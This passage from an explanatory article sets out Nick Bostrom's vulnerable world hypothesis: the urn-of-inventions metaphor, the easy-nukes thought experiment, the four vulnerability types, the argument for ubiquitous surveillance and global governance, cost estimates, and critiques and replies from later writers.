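# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for surveillance to prevent technological catastrophe

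## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the hypothesis its name and standard definition in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Although the hypothesis is broader and more hedged, most of the press attention went to one implication: if some future technology lets a handful of people kill hundreds of millions, the only general protection may be to monitor everybody in real time.

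Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or technology. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign of care or wisdom in technology policy. European ships and weapons were close to a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Tasmania, but those peoples had not invented them.

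The urn is a crude model of research, and Bostrom amends it. In the plain urn every color is a complete surprise, but scientists often have some idea where their work is heading, so he suggests that the balls have textures that give a clue to their color. He also suggests that elastic bands tie some balls to others, and that the urn is long and narrow because some inventions have to come before others. He replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors all grabbing at once. If texture gives a clue to color, a society has some control over the order of the draws, which it would not have with the plain urn, and can try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. Bostrom calls this differential technological development.

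### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might look like by changing the history of the atomic bomb. On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed and went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

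In this story, Szilard first considers keeping his discovery secret. But few physicists will agree to stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. In any case, physics keeps advancing, and before long a bright student could make the same discovery unaided.

So he recruits Albert Einstein and they write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The government might try to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure facilities. It would have to close university departments without being able to say why, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Some would guess right, and a few of those would tell colleagues to impress them. Someone who opposed the ban might publish the secret in protest. Even if everyone in the United States kept the secret, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

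The remaining option is to control the ingredients, but no society can give up metal. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain in the landscape for a long time, and people would hide batteries before the authorities came for them. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen would be destroying cities. The survivors would abandon the cities and live without electricity, among paid informers and police raids, and anyone caught with forbidden materials might be executed on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can assemble a bomb from the scrap. The knowledge of how to make one survives, so people could build bombs again once they relearned how to make sheet glass.

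The story is persuasive because it changes only a fact of physics, while Szilard, Einstein and Roosevelt behave much as they really did. In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation, but those efforts could rely on controlling a scarce material. The thought experiment gives good reason to think that the same institutions would fail against a bomb made from common materials. Bostrom does not use it to argue that such an easy way to make a bomb exists, and it gives no reason to think so.

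### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom's formal version of the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which Bostrom describes by three features:

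1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* Preventive policing means stopping a gravely illegal act before someone carries it out. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make such acts virtually impossible for an individual or small group, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
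3. *Diverse motivations.* There are many actors, with the range of motives one would expect of human beings. Most pursue money, power, status or comfort to a large extent. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' inability to fully prevent crimes by individuals. Even well-run states that forbid murder and try to prevent it still have murders. Societies can live with that failure rate while a murderer kills a few people, but they could not if it applied to people able to destroy a city.

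Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The economic criterion also far exceeds the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

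Such an event would still leave most of humanity alive. Bostrom set the threshold there because he wants to know when the consequences of continuing on the current path become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks that point comes well short of extinction. For readers who care mainly about extinction, he defines a separate version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH). It states that at some level of technology the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its future potential. The x-VWH is a much stronger claim, and evidence for the ordinary hypothesis need not support it.

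Because of the word "unless," the hypothesis could be true even in a world that never suffers a catastrophe, provided that world had built the necessary institutions in time. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous capability. It may close again if an affordable defense arrives, or if civilization regresses and loses the capability. While it is open, people may still prevent the catastrophe by changing the world order enough to contain the danger, which Bostrom calls stabilization. The hypothesis specifies only "at some point," so a few decades without a catastrophe do little to refute it.

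### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, which is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the present world order, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In his three other types, the people who do the damage have ordinary motives.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that would survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wider radius, and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have suffered relatively little damage, or might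 at least have expected to. In a crisis, fear that the other side was about to attack would have been enough to give each side a reason to attack first.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation even if no single actor is powerful enough to cause it. Bostrom calls his example "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, emissions from the same cars and power stations might have put the world on course for 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming, rather than the roughly three degrees in typical projections.

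The last category, Type-0, covers bad luck. A technology carries a hidden risk, and sensible people go ahead after an ordinary amount of checking and unintentionally cause devastation. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but people publicly raised the worry before the first run of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, as the physicist Robert Park recounts in his review *End of the world?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003).

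Bostrom answers this reassurance by pointing out that calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of six megatons, with a range of four to eight. They assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Twelve years earlier, physicists on the Manhattan Project had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a mistake in that calculation could have led to human extinction.

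Of the four types, only Type-1 makes monitoring individuals central. Dangerous warming builds up over years, so a government can measure emissions and penalize polluters afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape. In a first-strike crisis the dangerous actors are governments, and knowing everything about its own citizens does not make a state less tempted to strike first. Bostrom notes that stronger domestic control may even have made wars between states worse, since it helped governments tax, conscript and spread propaganda. In a Type-0 case, monitoring would find no plot, because the researchers believe their experiment is safe.

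With easy nukes, by contrast, the attackers are few, they could be anyone, and punishment does not deter those who accept their own death. Holding them to account afterwards comes too late to save the city. They have to be found while they are still preparing, which requires some way of seeing what private individuals are doing. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a Type-2b invention that makes criminal organizations far easier to scale up and that states might contain only with much stronger surveillance. But the case for watching everyone depends on Type-1.

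### How easy, and how destructive?

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to use, and more of one makes up for less of the other. Bostrom's extreme example is a thermonuclear weapon that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would clearly qualify. He also considers "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons, well below that of the Hiroshima bomb. This would make a well-funded terrorist group considerably more dangerous, but it might not amount to a civilizational vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive.

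In "moderately easy bio-doom", an attack again takes five semi-skilled people a year of work, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions even if released at only one point. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom gives no formula, but expected deaths are roughly *N* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the number of people or groups able to carry out an attack, *p* is the fraction of them who would do it, and *d* is the number of deaths from each attack. Making a technology easier to use raises *N*, and making it more destructive raises *d*. The deadlier each attack is, the fewer it takes to reach 1.2 billion deaths. It would take about 1,200 successful attacks that kill a million people each, but only twelve that kill a hundred million each. If one attack could kill billions, a single success would be enough, so the average is no longer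 informative and the chance that anyone succeeds is what matters.

The product leaves out time, and the two scenarios differ in timing almost as much as in death toll. After the first moderately easy nuke, governments know the threat and have a chance to react before the next. After the first release of the biological agent, it is too late to learn from it. Easy nukes fall between these cases. One bomb ruins one city, and a lone attacker would struggle to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without being caught, but hundreds of separate attackers could attack as many cities without knowing of each other.

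Bostrom cites Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, as evidence that groups of the required size and determination exist. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. These cases are decent evidence that such groups appear from time to time, but weaker evidence that they would release something certain to kill billions, including their own supporters.

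### Earlier versions of the idea

Thinkers had been discussing similar ideas since the week of Hiroshima. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) was still writing *The Atomic Bomb* when he learned of the second bomb, on Nagasaki. He concluded that "Either war or civilization must end". He expected another world war to destroy the large cities on both sides and leave small farming communities without the resources or skill to build more bombs, an outcome close to that of Bostrom's pessimistic scenario. Russell wanted an international authority to control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic weapons. He doubted that Washington or Moscow would agree to this, and considered American hegemony as a less desirable substitute. His problem belongs with Type-2a because he was worried about states.

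Two months later, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell asked how hard atomic bombs are to make, which is the question behind easy nukes. He recalled a wartime rumor that some "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might blow up civilization, and he considered what would have followed if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock. He thought it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralized police state, because cheap weapons strengthen the weak against their rulers. Bostrom draws nearly the opposite lesson, since in his story cheap bombs drive whatever authorities are left toward harsher policing than any before.

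The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?* that until the early twentieth century, industrial societies could absorb the tensions that technology created by spreading over more territory and into larger political units. Now they were running out of room to expand, and technology had to advance in a world "both undersized and underorganized". He blamed the crisis on these structural conditions, not on accidents or human error. Bostrom looks for a general ability to stabilize the world against whatever is invented, while von Neumann, in the closing passage reproduced in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance and specified only the human qualities needed: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

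By 2000 the worry had shifted from states to individuals. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, whereas knowledge alone would be enough for the dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication made the danger worse, because an organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply. Joy also made the central point of Bostrom's urn metaphor, that an idea cannot be taken back once it has been discovered. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, and he admitted that checking whether they had done so would require a substantial loss of privacy. Bostrom agrees about particular lines of research (he would discourage work on cheaper ways of enriching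 uranium, for instance) but regards a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinous.

In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2003) imagined a world in which millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrationality or error could kill everyone. But he suspected that the world would never get that far, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and the repeated shocks might corrode society. If Rees is right, a slow decline could come before any black ball. In *Our Final Hour*, as quoted in Park's review in Issues in Science and Technology, he put the odds that present civilization survives the century at "no better than fifty-fifty".

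Bostrom gives no such number, and says that proving the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper. He considers its truth an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. This is a much weaker claim than Rees's odds, and harder to attack. To dismiss the hypothesis, a critic has to be confident about every technology that anyone will ever invent, whereas Bostrom needs only enough doubt to make precautions worth discussing. But he also says that the hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true.

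## How does the hypothesis become a case for watching everyone?

Bostrom gets from the hypothesis to surveillance by elimination. He lists the ways of making a vulnerable world safe, argues that most of them would fail against some possible black ball, and is left with two. He does not number his premises, but for a Type-1 vulnerability they come to roughly this:

1. Continued technological development may at some point give individuals or small groups an easy way to cause mass destruction.
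2. There are four ways to stabilize the world against this: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.
3. Restricting technology and changing motives cannot give general protection. Neither can secrecy, control of materials, deterrence or greater caution.
4. Global governance does not by itself stop an individual. Police have to do that, and governance has to make sure that every state's police do it.
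5. Policing that reliable requires ubiquitous surveillance, meaning continuous real-time monitoring of everyone, close enough to intercept preparations for mass destruction.
6. Such a system takes years to build, and the warning may be much shorter.
7. There is therefore a reason to develop the capacity in advance, and the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason.

The argument depends heavily on the word "general" in the third premise. Bostrom accepts that the measures he rejects would help against many dangerous technologies, but he rejects them because, for each one, he can describe a technology it would fail to stop. Eliminating them shows only that surveillance is the best candidate left, not that it would work. Bostrom is fairly cautious about whether it would. He thinks it plausible that a state using today's technology to the full could stabilize "a considerable chunk"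 of the Type-1 cases.

### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, so stopping technological development would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Even if that were possible, he thinks the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing particular lines of work is more realistic and can give people more time to prepare, but it would not permanently protect against a weapon that is much easier to develop than any defense against it.

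At the 2019 TED conference, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, told Bostrom that states had negotiated their way through the nuclear threat and asked why they should not now negotiate strict rules for synthetic biology (transcribed on the subtitling site Amara). Bostrom agreed that tighter control of DNA synthesis would be desirable. But he thought it plausible that, as the world is now, someone would make a dangerous discovery if one was possible, and he added that a black ball could come from another field.

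The second route is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from a Type-1 vulnerability by only 5 or 10 percent. The estimate is low because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, or how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so a technology that requires one to ten attackers is about as probable as one that requires a hundred to a thousand.

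Bostrom gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his figures. Suppose that *R* people would use the technology and that *K* of them are needed to cause devastation. Halving *R* prevents devastation only if *K* lies between *R*/2 and *R*. If *K* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and *R* on a logarithmic scale, halving *R* removes log 2 / log *R* of the risk, which is 10 percent if *R* is a thousand and 5 percent if *R* is a million. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million would be about 8,300 people worldwide, and halving that number would remove just under 8 percent of the risk.

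The estimate depends on the assumption that researchers don't know how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. If they knew that a particular weapon would take several thousand separate attackers, halving the number of willing people might prevent devastation altogether, but it would do almost nothing if one attacker were enough.

Changing people's motives looks more promising where only a few actors matter than it does for Type-2b vulnerabilities. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type-2b, he imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 percent, this would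 avert disaster only if the saving fell between the two figures.

### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

Bostrom also considers more specific countermeasures, including secrecy. One problem, which Szilard faced in the easy-nukes story, is that other people can make the same discovery. Secrecy also gets harder to maintain as more people know. If each of *n* scientists independently has a probability *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a hundred scientists and a 5 percent chance each, that is more than 99 percent. Journals can do little to prevent publication, because an author whom one journal turns away can go to another or post the paper online. Attempts at restraint can also backfire. When scientists publicly debated whether to withhold certain results on avian flu, the controversy drew more attention to the results than ordinary publication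 would have.

Controlling materials fails when the ingredients are already in every home, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. Deterrence also fails against the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even if the police were certain to catch them.

Caution helps mainly with Type-0 accidents, and only if careless researchers with the same equipment don't come after the careful ones. One laboratory's caution does not stop a terrorist. A risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads someone to take another measure, and it can raise the risk if attackers learn from it what is possible.

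Bostrom does not list defenses that limit the damage after an attack, such as better air filtration, among his four routes. He includes them under differential technological development, but does not rely on them because some weapons may have no affordable defense. That is true of some imaginable weapons, but the elimination argument does not establish how many of the likely weapons lack an affordable defense.

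### Why one unmonitored state could be enough

Policing and global governance solve different problems. In the safe-first-strike case, a world authority could ban nuclear weapons and send inspectors. In the easy-nukes case, a ban would add little because destroying a city is already illegal everywhere.

Governance still matters there, because some states might not police their own people closely enough. Bostrom's example is again a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. A country might refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy or its people care more about freedom. Bostrom compares such a country, however well run otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to everyone else would be far greater. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Bostrom and van der Merwe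 set an even higher standard, arguing that even one person evading the network is too many if the technology is destructive and easy enough.

The strictness of this requirement depends on the weapon. Suppose a country of ten million people has no monitoring, and one person in a million would attack. With easy nukes, its ten attackers could destroy ten cities, which would be horrifying but well short of 1.2 billion deaths. The danger would grow if people traveled there to build their bombs, though other states could search whatever came across the border. A contagious agent could spread worldwide from any country where it was first released, so the case for monitoring every country is much stronger for a self-spreading weapon than for one that destroys a city at a time.

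Bostrom and van der Merwe use "effective global governance" to mean a world order with a single decision-making entity at the top. This could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they do not choose among these. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough. He is describing the minimum the argument requires, which does not include the consent of the people under surveillance.

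### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any moment without the inmate knowing.

In Bostrom's sketch, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues, and send suspicious feeds to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex that operates day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who continues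 a forbidden activity despite repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can do its job, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

The system would have some privacy protections. Software would blur intimate parts of the body, and it could hide faces and name tags until investigators needed them. Other software and human supervisors would watch the freedom officers for abuse. Encryption would not protect wearers from the authorities, however, because the cameras would show what people typed and what was on their screens.

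Bostrom offers the details only as an illustration and mentions variants. Eyeglasses could replace the necklace. An anonymized clip could go to a hundred randomly chosen citizens instead of an officer, and the authorities would see the full version only if at least ten of them thought it needed a closer look. In a partial version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear tags. This would be far less intrusive, but it would miss any attacker who had given no sign beforehand.

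Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the full range of uses such a system could have. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he remarked that some people had nonetheless accused him of advocating the freedom tag.

### Would it cost less than 1 percent of world GDP?

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. He does not estimate what the system would actually cost. He also does not specify whether he means nominal GDP, which converts currencies at market exchange rates, or GDP at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

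With about 8.3 billion people in the world, the total would be about US$1.16 trillion a year. That is just under 1 percent of world GDP in 2026, which is roughly US$120 trillion in nominal terms. At purchasing-power parity, world GDP is more than US$200 trillion, and the share is between 0.5 and 0.6 percent. When Bostrom published the paper in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people and a nominal GDP of around US$88 trillion. The share was then about 1.2 percent, so the claim that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP held only at purchasing-power parity. Nominal GDP is probably the better measure for the hardware, since cameras and chips sell at world prices, while officers' wages would vary by country.

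The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show whether anyone could run the system for US$140 a head. That sum would have to pay for the device, the data connection, the AI analysis, the officers and the response units. If an officer costs US$20,000 a year, one for every thousand people would cost US$20 a head. One for every hundred people would cost US$200 a head, more than the whole budget. To keep the number of officers low enough, the AI would have to dismiss nearly all the material it analysed without human help.

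The cost would also be a heavier burden in poorer countries. Where output per person is below US$1,000 a year, US$140 is more than 14 percent of that output. Richer states would presumably have to pay for much of the system abroad, because a gap in coverage anywhere could defeat its purpose.

Bostrom thinks that at this price the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figures for the savings. States would save this money only if they used the system against ordinary crime, which is a much wider use than intercepting people preparing mass destruction.

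### Why build it before the threat appears?

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the system if they waited until a black ball came into view. Even with political support, a reliable system would take many years to set up, and a vulnerability might emerge with far less notice. For example, a biology laboratory might publish a paper in *Science*, and a few days later a blogger might explain how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. In a bad case, Bostrom thinks, the time available could be hours or days.

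International agreement could be slower still. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and they could have reduced it greatly by giving up most of their weapons. That would also have saved money, since Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a counterexample. But he would not want to depend on that kind of success when the deadline might be a few days away.

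Bostrom proposes that states consider developing the means for intrusive monitoring and real-time interception in advance, but switching them on fully only if a threat appears. He concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism."

The timing argument is weaker for easy nukes than for such an agent, because the first ruined city would be a warning. Bostrom expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would support a crash program and even accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

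Bostrom sees part of the difficulty when he notes that the political will for strong preventive measures may never appear without spectacular warnings. But the system would have to be built early because there may be no warning. The public would have to agree to the cameras, the monitoring stations and the legal powers before anyone could name the weapon they were meant to stop. Surveillance could instead expand gradually. Bostrom suggests that people may accept more and more monitoring for the sake of convenience, targeted advertising or the prevention of lesser crimes, until full surveillance is only a small further step. The infrastructure would then exist, but it would have been built for purposes that have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

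A "standby" system would also need more in place than the word implies. To work within hours, it would need people who already had the tags or lived among the sensors, a network that could already carry the data, and officers who already knew their jobs. The software would also have to recognize preparations that nobody had thought of when engineers trained it. Once a recipe was public, the authorities could tell the system what to look for, but they would have to do so before the first attacker finished.

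### How strong is Bostrom's conclusion?

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He therefore argues that people should view these measures more favorably than they otherwise would. He does not say whether the reasons for them outweigh the reasons against. He also notes that he has written almost nothing about the potential downsides, and that readers should not take this to mean the downsides are small.

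The case for surveillance strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability of the hypothesis, so the expected benefit of surveillance can be written as *p* × *s* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the danger, *s* is the share of it that surveillance would remove and *L* is the loss if the danger occurs. Because *L* is so large, even a small *p* can give a benefit worth taking seriously. But a lower *p* does not reduce the burdens of surveillance, because people would bear them whether or not the danger was real.

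The *p* that matters for surveillance is also smaller than the probability that the hypothesis is true. If the only black ball in the urn were a technology that made a first strike safe, the hypothesis would be true, but monitoring private citizens would achieve very little. Bostrom states the proportion for surveillance and global governance together, but for surveillance alone the relevant figure is closer to the probability of a Type-1 vulnerability.

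Bostrom also argues that the hypothesis supports only a capacity to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. It does not support surveillance for other purposes, unless that surveillance helps create this capacity.

Press reports after the TED conference mostly dropped these qualifications. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Bostrom argued mass surveillance "will be necessary" to stop humanity from destroying itself. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, said he had argued in favor of it, but added that he claimed only that it may be necessary. On stage, Bostrom had stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both surveillance and global governance.

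Among the policy implications at the head of the paper, Bostrom writes that civilization "would need" ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions of this type. This is easy to misread as a recommendation. In the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, its author cited the passage and replied to a critic that, if one assumes such black balls exist, Bostrom explicitly advocates surveillance. Even on that assumption, the passage only makes surveillance a condition of general protection, and someone could accept this and still judge that the protection does not justify the surveillance. But Bostrom does lean toward surveillance. He suggests that the added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and he spends most of the paper on the considerations in its favor.

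The Aeon essay reaches the same conclusion as the paper. Bostrom and van der Merwe repeat that they offer no judgment on the balance of the arguments, and they admit that none of the general solutions seems very appealing. Both texts recommend starting with partial measures in areas such as biotechnology, and both end by warning that fundamental changes in policing and governance may be the only way to make civilization safe.

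In later interviews Bostrom has sounded, if anything, less committed. Speaking to UnHerd in 2023, he gave a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" that nobody could ever overthrow as an example of an existential risk. Surveillance could therefore cause the kind of harm that, in the strongest version of the argument, it is supposed to prevent. On the Clearer Thinking podcast the following year, he said his gut sympathies lay with individuals who defy the state, but on reflection he did not know what would make the future go best and was "more on the agnostic end". He expected monitoring to increase whether or not this was a good thing. As a benign version he suggested a small village scaled up, where everyone knows how everyone else has behaved and a fraud cannot move on to the next victim.

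Asked in a still later interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, whether the world is already vulnerable, he said that AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from a possible stage of civilization-destroying vulnerability. By his own timing argument, if they are that close, it may already be too late to start on a system that takes many years to build. He did not call for one, and he listed the use of AI to run totalitarian regimes among the risks the world will have to manage.

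## Is there reason to think such a technology can exist?

An optimist can point out that people have been inventing things for thousands of years, and that no invention, including dynamite, nerve gas and gene editing, has yet destroyed the civilization that made it. From this record, it seems reasonable to conclude that black balls are extremely rare, or that the urn contains none.

How much a record of harmless inventions tells us about future ones depends on what one assumed beforehand. If every invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and all values of that chance are equally likely at the outset, then after *n* harmless inventions the chance that the next one is black is 1/(*n* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After ten thousand harmless inventions, that is about one in ten thousand. But Bostrom's hypothesis is about everything people will invent if they carry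 on, and the chance that at least one of the next *n* inventions is black is *n*/(2*n* + 1), which is almost exactly one half for large *n*. If one instead starts with even odds that there are no black balls at all, and otherwise keeps the same assumptions, the chance of a black ball among the next ten thousand inventions is only about one in 20,000.

Both calculations also rely on old inventions being representative of new ones. Until 1945 no single weapon could destroy a city, so looms and steam engines are weak evidence of how dangerous engineered organisms are. Inventions could plausibly have devastated the world for only about the last eighty years. People have also become better at coping with disasters in that time, so later inventions need not be more dangerous overall.

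Another problem is that only survivors can count the inventions. If a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any observer would find a clean record whether the urn was dangerous or safe. This objection is strong for extinction but much weaker for the ordinary hypothesis, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of humanity, which would leave many people to record it. The absence of any such event is therefore evidence, though only about the kinds of technology people have had so far.

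Near misses are more informative than the fact that no nuclear war occurred, because survivors can study them. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a set of nuclear near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability was very low throughout. If Kennedy was right, luck played a large part in avoiding war, though the danger came from states and not from individuals with weapons that are easy to make.

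Bostrom goes further and attributes the whole record to luck. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science. He also thinks researchers could map much of the future course of technology.

### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the optimist's position the Friendly World Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life, and he thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume it without having argued for it. He thinks the assumption made sense while even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the last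 hundred years of science should make people seriously consider that it may be wrong.

Nielsen regards the friendly and vulnerable worlds as ends of a continuum, and chose not to define the friendly world as the negation of the vulnerable one. As worded, both definitions can hold at once. For example, a technology that was certain to kill a fifth of humanity but could never kill everyone else would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation without extinguishing civilization. The opposite of Nielsen's friendly world is closer to the x-VWH, Bostrom's version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe.

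For Nielsen, the disagreement depends on whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that nobody could effectively govern. He warns against trusting intuition here, even an expert's. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen also calculates that if someone could efficiently turn electricity into a nuclear explosion, the energy for a kiloton would cost roughly $50,000 at about five cents per kilowatt-hour. The scarcity of the material, rather than the cost of the energy, therefore keeps nuclear weapons out of private hands, and before 1933 it was not obvious that any such obstacle would exist.

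One common reply is that if catastrophe were really easy to cause, it would have happened by chance already. People have argued this about "ice-nine", a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. The Earth has had oceans for billions of years, so if ice-nine could form easily, it would have. Nielsen accepts that this argument has some force, but he points out that the number of possible arrangements of molecules is exponentially large and that random processes produce new ones extremely slowly. For example, a protein of only 100 amino acids can have 20^100 different sequences, or about 10^130, while the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms, so almost none of these sequences have ever formed. Someone who understands the chemistry doesn't have to search at random and can look directly among the promising arrangements.

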